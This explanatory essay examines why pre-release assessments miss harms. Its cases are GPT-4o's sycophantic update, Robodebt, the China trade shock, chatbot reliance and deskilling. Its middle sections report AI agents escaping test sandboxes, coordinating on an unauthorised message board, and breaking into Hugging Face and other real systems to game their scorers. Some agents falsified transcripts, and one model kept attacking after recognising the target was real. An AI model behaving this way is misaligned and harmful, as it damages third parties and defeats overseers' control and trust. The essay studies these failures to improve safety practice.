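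The same caution applies to the elections. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-argued champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Their experiments do not show that AI has changed an election result. But the 2024 counts are not evidence that it hasn't, because those were counts of fakes, and a chatbot can change a voter's mind without faking anything.

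## Harms that pre-release assessments missed

The harm OpenAI forecast for GPT-2 largely did not occur. Assessors also make the opposite error of missing harms that a system causes during testing or after approval.

### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

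OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests concentrated on what a malicious user could do with the model, but also covered its answers on subjects such as suicide. Staff with experience of designing models spent time talking to it. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users.

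The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to decide whether the testers' unease outweighed the good test results, and it chose to release the new version.

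OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the fault clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured approval. Suppose 50 users in each half of a trial describe a bad business plan. The old version criticises all 50 plans, and 20 users give it a thumbs-down. The new version praises all 50 plans, and none give it a thumbs-down. The new version scores better, though its 50 users received worse advice.

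Users' approval probably also helped cause the fault. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing whether users approve of a model is not an independent check if the developer trained the model to win their approval.

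Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the expert testers. OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong decision, though this is easier to see in hindsight. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be harmless. If they usually felt some unease, their doubts about this update were a weaker warning than they now appear.

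OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let some volunteers try updates early. It also said that faults such as deception and unreliability could now block a launch, even without numerical evidence. Previously, it had used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress. Its later forecasts for GPT-5.4 still left out general flattery.

The fault came to light within days because it was blatant. A model that flattered users less obviously would also have done well in the trial, and might never have drawn enough complaints for anyone to investigate.

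### A break-in during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, partly to decide what safeguards the models would need. The AI agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Many got around these limits, and some broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have in order to measure the models' capabilities, so the safety of the test depended heavily on the sandbox.

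Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

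The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the program to check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. It still gave them access to 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In this case, the harm came from tests meant to inform deployment decisions. People who assess a model before release normally assume that it can do harm only once it is released. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so an assessment prompted by a planned release would not have covered it.

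OpenAI had already warned in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to manage every other risk. But for models with High cyber capability, the framework required only security controls during development, and it required safeguards against misaligned models only for large-scale internal deployment.

A commentary from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but found the planned safeguards inadequate. Even so, one of the outside investigators titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. People can evidently list a danger, and read others' warnings about it, without expecting it to happen soon.

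OpenAI also had several warnings while the tests were running.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | Leaders handling the July outage were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
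| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another security alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and made the connection the next day |

Most of this timeline relies on OpenAI's own account. The investigators spent six days at the company, took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they focused mainly on 7 to 13 July, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI set those dates. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how the company had responded to them. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, which is a problem for any assessment that relies on transcripts.

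OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. In a later test, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Tests of the finished product would therefore have given little warning of the danger in the laboratory.

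OpenAI already had software that searched models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on the tests involved. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident with an upgraded version, the software flagged it more than 30 hours before the point where the agents breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test because OpenAI had by then studied the attack in detail. A new escape in September is better evidence. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later.

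OpenAI has also changed what it assesses. In August it was preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company no longer relies on sandboxing alone, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems to find weaknesses.

### Three more break-ins

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

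Anthropic assumed that the test environments had no internet access, and told the models so in its instructions. The environments did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied them. The models were supposed to break into fictional companies, but went on to attack real ones. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems.

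Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the first day of the review and found all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its transcripts, in some cases for about three months. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic acknowledges that it or Irregular could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran.

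Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for much of what happened, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real but carried on. The internal research model involved in the third incident stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern in this, because the research model was the newest, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

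### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to reclaim supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The system used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it is a useful case because a Royal Commission has established what officials knew before the scheme began. According to the inquiry's report, Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging".

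Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but averaging spread a longer period's income evenly across its fortnights. Suppose a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and receives benefits, then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 of income for each fortnight she was unemployed, so she appears to owe money for benefits she was entitled to.

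The department recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to the broadcaster SBS. That is an average of about A$1,900 each.

The early assessment of the Robodebt scheme was thin. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* recounts that an internal planning minute did not identify the law as a barrier. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department, had reservations in 2014 because nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. A director shared her reservations but felt pressed for time.

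In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But LSJ reports that Social Services told Human Services in January and February 2015 that the law would need to change. The government included the scheme in that year's budget anyway, ran it as a pilot and then expanded it.

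Warnings continued after the launch. In January 2017 Mark Gladman, a lawyer at Human Services, called the arguments for averaging "weak" and urged the department to get advice from the government's solicitor, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). Tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases, and oversight bodies held several inquiries. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme still continued until 2019.

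Someone who received a debt notice could see that her own figures were wrong, but not that the same method was producing errors in thousands of other cases. Officials could have checked for such errors during the pilot by comparing averaged incomes with payslips for a few hundred people. The harm also went beyond money. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In the government's response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

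Because legal advice never reached the right people, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that new policy proposals include the legal advice and state whether they need a change in the law (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report*, 2024).

### Four kinds of failure

An assessment can miss a harm in four ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Kind of failure | Example | What might have helped |
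|---|---|---|
| Harm not listed | Robodebt's planning minute named no legal barrier | Review by lawyers and outsiders |
| Listed but not measured | OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no release test for it | A test that can block a launch |
| Measured but outweighed | Managers went ahead despite testers' doubts about GPT-4o | A rule about who can stop a launch, and on what evidence |
| Outside the assessed stage | Agents broke into real systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them | A safety assessment of the test itself |

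The word "measured" applies only loosely to the doubts about GPT-4o, because the testers had an impression but no figure. The lawyers' advice on Robodebt belongs in the same row because officials had a clear finding and still went ahead.

A new test would have done little about Robodebt, because the government already had the answer. Whether a harm counts as missed also depends on whose knowledge is considered. In November 2014, one department's plans did not mention that averaging was illegal, while another department's lawyers confirmed that it was. At OpenAI, one team had seen a message board in May that the leaders dealing with the July outage did not know about. In both cases the organisation had failed to pass on a warning, but someone who read only the final assessment might blame a lack of foresight.

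### Why these cases give no failure rate

A single break-in refutes the claim that a sandbox will always hold, but it doesn't show how often assessments fail, because an assessment that prevents a harm rarely produces an incident report. The table compares two hypothetical methods of assessment.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases assessed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Releases with a serious fault | 50 | 10 |
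| Faults caught before release | 45 | 6 |
| Faults missed | 5 | 4 |
| Share of faults missed | 10% | 40% |

Method A missed a much smaller share of the faults than method B, but a reader of case reports, which would list five failures from A and four from B, might conclude that A was slightly worse. The reader would also need to know how many faults each method caught. Companies rarely publish the faults they catch, although OpenAI did confirm that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

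The known cases also leave out harms that nobody has discovered. Anthropic's incidents became public only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, so the number of known cases depends on how hard people look. A sudden increase in reports may mean that more harm is occurring or that more companies have checked their records.

Anthropic's review is unusual because it gives the number of test runs as well as the number of incidents. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the summary in the OECD's public incident database, mentions the three organisations but not the number of runs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, or about 4 in every 100,000. The rate may differ widely between test scenarios. Four of the six runs used the same fictional company, which shared its name with a real website. If only 40 runs had used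 that scenario, its break-in rate would have been one in ten. The models were also tested without their usual safeguards, so the overall rate does not show how often a released model would break into a real company.

METR wants outside investigators to be able to search a developer's training data for similar incidents and count them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The count could include failed attempts that did no damage, which seldom reach an incident database.

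## Whether diffuse and delayed harms can be anticipated

Most of those harms left evidence, such as a breached server or a wrong debt notice, that could be traced to one system. A diffuse harm may leave no evidence in any single case, and evidence of a delayed harm may appear only after people have stopped looking.

### How large a trial has to be

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people (The Decoder, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*). Any large population includes people in such distress, so the figure does not mean that ChatGPT caused it.

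Now imagine that a new model raised the share from 0.15 to 0.165 per cent. This rise is invented, and nobody has observed one like it. It would mean another 120,000 people in distress each week. To detect it, OpenAI could give the old model to one random group of users and the new model to another. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80 per cent power. The number of people needed in each group is then:

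n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.0015 and 0.00165, n is about 1.1 million. If the new model doubled the rate, about 15,700 people per group would be enough. Detecting a small rise takes such large groups because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

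OpenAI could run this trial, because two groups of 1.1 million make up less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's users. A university, a hospital or a start-up with 50,000 customers could not enrol enough people. But OpenAI would have to release the model to over a million people to run the trial, so it would not be a test before release in the ordinary sense.

The calculation also assumes perfect measurement. OpenAI cautions that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. If its software found 90 per cent of the true cases and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it would flag 0.235 per cent of users with the old model and 0.248 per cent with the new one. The trial would then need about 2.1 million people per group.

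Someone also has to decide to measure this outcome. A developer who tested for 200 possible harms at the 5 per cent significance level would expect about ten false alarms even if the new model were harmless. Using a stricter significance threshold to prevent them would raise the required sample to about 2.8 million people per group, assuming perfect measurement.

### Harms from many systems together

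A trial that compares two models misses harms that many systems cause together, just as separate assessments of ten trade agreements would miss their combined effect on beef farmers. If each of eight popular assistants added 0.08 percentage points to the share of school-leavers who cannot write a letter without help, a regulator who ignored effects below 0.1 points would pass them all, though together they could add 0.64 points.

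Environmental assessors call this the problem of cumulative effects, and US rules have required federal agencies to consider it since the late 1970s. Reviews suggest that assessors often neglect it in practice. McCold and Holman (1995) examined 89 short US environmental assessments and found that only 35 mentioned cumulative impacts, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Cooper and Sheate (2002) examined 50 British environmental statements and found that about half used the term or something like it, but only nine discussed the effects.

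Duinker and Greig (2006) argue in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* that cumulative effects assessment fails because it is done one project at a time. A mining company seeking approval for its own mine has little reason to study neighbouring mines and often has no access to their data. Duinker and Greig recommend studying a whole region under several possible futures instead.

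No AI developer knows how its competitors' users behave, so a statistics office or regulator would have to measure the total effect across products. That would reveal a harm sooner, but it would not show which product to change.

### Users who change their habits

People also change how they use a system once they trust it. Suppose an assistant gets 4 per cent of its answers wrong. New users check half of the answers and catch every error in those they check, so they miss errors in 2 per cent of answers. A year later the developer has cut the error rate to 3 per cent, but users now check only one answer in ten, so they miss errors in 2.7 per cent and are worse off.

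Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, call such changes "secondary effects". Their examples include over-reliance on a chatbot, which builds up over many conversations. Further changes, such as effects on an organisation's productivity, may take longer still.

### The China shock

Trade provides the best-studied case of delayed harm from a decision that officials had assessed. The United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) the following year. The U.S. International Trade Commission had published the official forecast, *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession*, in 1999.

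The Commission used a general equilibrium model to estimate the effect of tariff cuts China had offered. It forecast that US imports from China would be 6.9 per cent higher and that US GDP and wages would each change by less than 0.05 per cent. The largest forecast falls in output were 1.9 per cent in footwear and leather and 1.2 per cent in clothing.

The Commission separately modelled the end of quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing. It expected China to supply over 30 per cent of US clothing imports by 2010, and warned that American clothing firms and their workers could suffer, mostly after 2004. It did not estimate job losses, because it lacked the data.

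*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, that differed in how closely their industries competed with Chinese imports. Chinese competition reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, or 55 per cent of the observed change. The surge in imports levelled off in 2010, but the more exposed zones still had lower employment and income per head nine years later.

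Economists had expected people to move away from the affected areas to find work. Bertrand (2021), in *Comments and Discussion*, notes that they largely did not. The Commission had forecast wages only as a national average, which could not show such local losses.

US imports from China rose from about $100 billion in 2000 to $365 billion in 2010, largely because China's economy was growing and reforming. As with NAFTA, it would therefore be unfair to judge the Commission's forecast against the whole growth in trade. Its forecast for the tariff cuts alone may have been reasonable.

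The Commission's more serious mistake was to leave out a change in American policy. It reasoned that, apart from the quotas, the United States would not have to change its own trade barriers, so the effects on the US economy would be indirect. But until 2000, low US tariffs on Chinese goods had depended on a yearly renewal that Congress could overturn. Pierce and Schott (2016) found that US manufacturing employment fell most in the industries where tariffs would have risen furthest without renewal. Once the threat of higher tariffs was gone, firms could safely move production to China. A model that includes only changes in the tariff itself would show no effect from removing that threat.

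### How long the evidence took

The Brexit forecasters expected damage too soon. Chinese imports did their damage early, but it took two decades to establish how long it lasted. Autor, Dorn and Hanson published their first major study in 2013, while the imports were still having their effect. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* explains that this made it impossible to separate temporary losses from lasting ones. The answer came in 2021, when a worker who had lost her job at 45 early in the shock would have been close to retirement.

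The same economists updated their account in a 2025 essay for Equitable Growth, *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*. They report that exposed areas began to recover strongly about a decade after the shock began. The recovery came from new workers, many of them too young to have had jobs when the shock began, and they mostly went into service work that paid less than the lost factory jobs. A good employment figure for an area could therefore hide the people the shock had harmed.

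Economists also disagree about the net effect of trade with China. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) estimated that Chinese competition had eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs by 2007, but that the United States gained overall, partly because goods became cheaper. Wang and colleagues (2018) counted the benefit to American firms that buy Chinese components, and concluded that the trade had raised total employment. Autor and colleagues accept that consumers gained, but find that many commuting zones still appear to have lost real income, even on generous estimates of that gain, and that local incomes diverged far more than standard trade models predict.

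Both sides can be right, because a small average gain is compatible with large local losses. The local losses matter more for an impact assessment, because governments could have prepared for them and the official forecast left them out.

Scott (1999), in *China Can Wait*, warned that the proposed deal would harm workers in both countries. Autor and colleagues find that the effects resembled those of the decline in coal-mining jobs since the 1980s, though they differed in size. In 1999 an assessor could already have studied how mining towns fared after the mines closed. That would not have shown how much China would export, but it would have cast doubt on the assumption that people who lose their jobs soon find others.

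### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Trials of AI have begun to detect some slow effects, although none has lasted long enough to show their long-term results. In one of the largest trials on emotional reliance, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. The people who used it most ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others.

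The participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all made people lonelier.

Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran trials with about 3,500 people in total, varying how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with its user. Over a month, models that sought a relationship produced growing signs of attachment in users but no clear benefit to their wellbeing. This suggests that developers can influence attachment through design choices, and can therefore test for it.

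In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests before release. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). In October it also estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and said an update had cut undesirable replies about emotional reliance by roughly 80 per cent.

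These figures measure the model's replies, not whether its users later saw more of their friends. Having a test also does not ensure an accurate forecast. OpenAI underestimated emotional reliance for GPT-5.4 despite having one.

### Lost skills and similar ideas

In 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at these clinics in the three months before and the three months after. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, which suggests that they had become worse at finding them unaided. The researchers did not control for everything that changed at the clinics, including the workload, so AI may not be the only cause.

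Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

An assessor who had measured only the practice scores would have recommended the ordinary chatbot. Detecting lost skill requires testing people without the tool, which a company that sells the tool has little reason to do.

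A harm can also be invisible in any individual's results. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. Liu and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students who did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT for several days. A month later, when all the students worked without it, the ideas of those who had used ChatGPT were still more alike. The sample was small, and nobody has shown the same effect in published books or scientific research.

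### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme delayed harm in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can do more of this work, each institution has less reason to take account of what people want.

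This can happen without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that does not, and a government that taxes AI companies depends less on its citizens. Changes in one institution also weaken the others, for example when rich firms lobby for laws that favour automated businesses. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can often neglect the public. They believe humanity could permanently lose control in this way, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

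Critics dispute that people would lose control if they lost their economic importance. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that this would happen if developers could make AI systems reliably do what their users intend. AI advisers could then warn people when an institution was turning against their interests, and people could act on the advice. Retired people also show that a group can keep its votes and property without working.

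Kulveit and colleagues can answer that pensioners depend on a state that still needs its workers, and that advisers help only people who still have power to use. The disagreement is hard to settle with evidence, because no society has yet replaced most human labour. They also give no date by which a given loss of influence should occur. Their argument could still guide monitoring, for which they propose indicators such as AI's share of the economy. A rise in that share would fit their argument, but it would also fit ordinary growth from a useful technology.

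### Writing scenarios

One way to anticipate such harms is to have people imagine them in detail. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) asked 119 people in the EU, including journalists, developers and ordinary news readers, to write short stories about how generative AI might affect the news. Involving people outside the industry broadened the range of harms identified, which the harm-listing software described earlier is also meant to do.

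Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write scenarios about harms from AI in the media, then rewrite each one as though a transparency rule from the EU's AI Act were in force. The 234 people who rated both versions thought the rule would reduce harms to work and wellbeing but do little about harms to social cohesion and security.

The ratings measure how plausible readers find the scenarios. Nobody has checked which scenarios came true, and a convincing story about the wrong harm could distract an assessor. Song and colleagues note that structured methods of imagining future risks are common in nuclear safety and aviation but still rare for AI. Here, these methods are useful for deciding what to measure.

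### Releasing in stages

Song and colleagues suggest that field tests of AI could begin with small, controlled groups and gradually expand, as drug trials do. But drug trials can miss serious safety problems. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration approved, after trials, between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a safety announcement. For half of the 71, the problem emerged more than four years after approval.

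This shows that passing staged trials leaves a substantial chance of later surprises, and that regulators find more of them if they keep looking. It is not an argument for skipping the trials, because nobody knows how many harms they prevented.

A staged release of an AI model helps detect delayed harm only if some people keep the old version, or go without, long enough for the harm to appear. A company that gives everyone the new model after two weeks no longer has a comparison group. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months but did not compare groups of users. Keeping millions of people on an older model for two years would be expensive, and could be unfair to them if the new model were better.

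### Choosing the measures before launch

Fixing the outcome measures in advance prevents a developer from picking whichever result looks best afterwards. Medicine provides good evidence that this matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease that a US government institute had funded. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. Other things changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

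Schwartz and colleagues propose a way to choose the measures for AI. In their example, a school is considering a chatbot. Teachers and parents first say what worries them, such as pupils and teachers deferring to the software. Evaluators turn these worries into behaviour they can observe, such as how often a teacher still reviews the material. They then test the chatbot with the people who would use it and continue to monitor it afterwards. The method addresses slow harms better than a benchmark does, but Schwartz and colleagues present no trial showing that schools that follow it avoid more harm.

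Registering a measure makes forecasting more honest, but the forecast can still miss harms. If a school registers only test scores and the damage is to friendships, its record will be accurate but won't show the damage.

### Publishing what happens after release

Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* urges developers to publish data on the effects of their models in use. The organisation, a non-profit that brings together companies and campaign groups, says that this is not yet an industry norm and that much of what the public knows comes from journalists. It cites the Anthropic Economic Index as one example of good practice.

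Outside economists have already used that index to study young workers' employment. OpenAI's figures on distress have also been useful, because without them nobody outside the company could have worked out how large a trial would need to be. However, OpenAI warns that future figures may not be comparable, because it is still refining its definitions and methods. A change in the definition could hide a 10% rise, or make one appear where there was none.

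*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars to show how easily people misread compliance data. California required companies to report how often their test cars' automated driving disengaged. A company could have a low rate because its cars were good or because it tested them on easy roads. Crash reports have a similar weakness, because a company whose cars drive further will have more crashes. A better study compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers, but researchers would need hundreds of millions of miles to make that comparison for rare, severe crashes.

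Published data on AI need a denominator, such as the number of users or conversations, and a suitable comparison group. Lin and colleagues also point out that the company usually holds the best data and has an interest in the result.

### Reviews with a trigger

Monitoring achieves little unless somebody has to act on the results. A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that a review will start if a count reaches a certain level. Suppose a company checks 100,000 different users each month, expects to find 150 cases of some harm, and promises a review if it finds 180. If the true rate rises by a tenth, the monthly count will reach 180 only about one month in eight. But the total for the year would be about 1,980 instead of 1,800, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. For diffuse harm, a trigger based on accumulated totals therefore works better than one based on monthly counts.

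The China shock tested triggers in practice. When China joined the WTO, it agreed that for 12 years other members could restrict imports of a Chinese product if a surge disrupted their markets. American firms or unions could petition the International Trade Commission, which investigated and reported to the president. The Commission found disruption in four of the first six cases, but President George W. Bush refused to restrict imports in any of them. President Obama approved the first restrictions, on tyres, in 2009, when most of the surge was over.

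The trigger detected harm, but the president could still decline to act, and several refusals made it nearly useless to the workers concerned. Presidents had reason to refuse, since restrictions would have raised prices for other Americans. The procedure also dealt with one product at a time, so it could not respond to a town losing a little work in each of ten industries.

An AI company could avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance on the response as well as the trigger, for example by promising to restore the previous model while it investigates. This is practical for a fault in a model's replies, but it would not help people who have already lost a skill.

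### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Every year the US Treasury asks insurers what an invented terrorist attack would cost them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose doing the same for AI. In the Treasury's 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury specifies the location, the buildings affected and how long the cloud service is down. Insurers then estimate the claims and how much they and the government would each pay.

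All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 per cent respond. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the exercise forces people to think about countermeasures, and that underwriters will be less likely to exaggerate because they are used to having money at stake.

The evidence that the programme works is mostly about the insurance market. Carpenter and colleagues cite official reports that it has made private terrorism insurance more robust, but they do not compare any estimate with the losses from a real attack. Insurers are also told what attack to assume and asked only what it would cost, so they do not estimate how likely the attack is.

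Doubts about the data date from the start of the programme. Lyon, in *Modelling the unthinkable*, reports that Washington DC's insurance regulator called terrorism models inherently unreliable because they relied on too little data to quantify human behaviour. For AI, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that the government first build a database of incidents, since insurers lack figures on how often losses occur and how large they are. It notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature.

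Pricing works much better for sudden disasters with clear costs than for slow or scattered harms. Song and colleagues warn that insurers' methods can miss risks that come from interacting causes or from system-wide features that are hard to price. The Treasury's exercise counts losses that an insurance policy would cover. A doctor who misses more growths may eventually face a claim, but no policy lets a thousand writers claim because their stories have become more alike.
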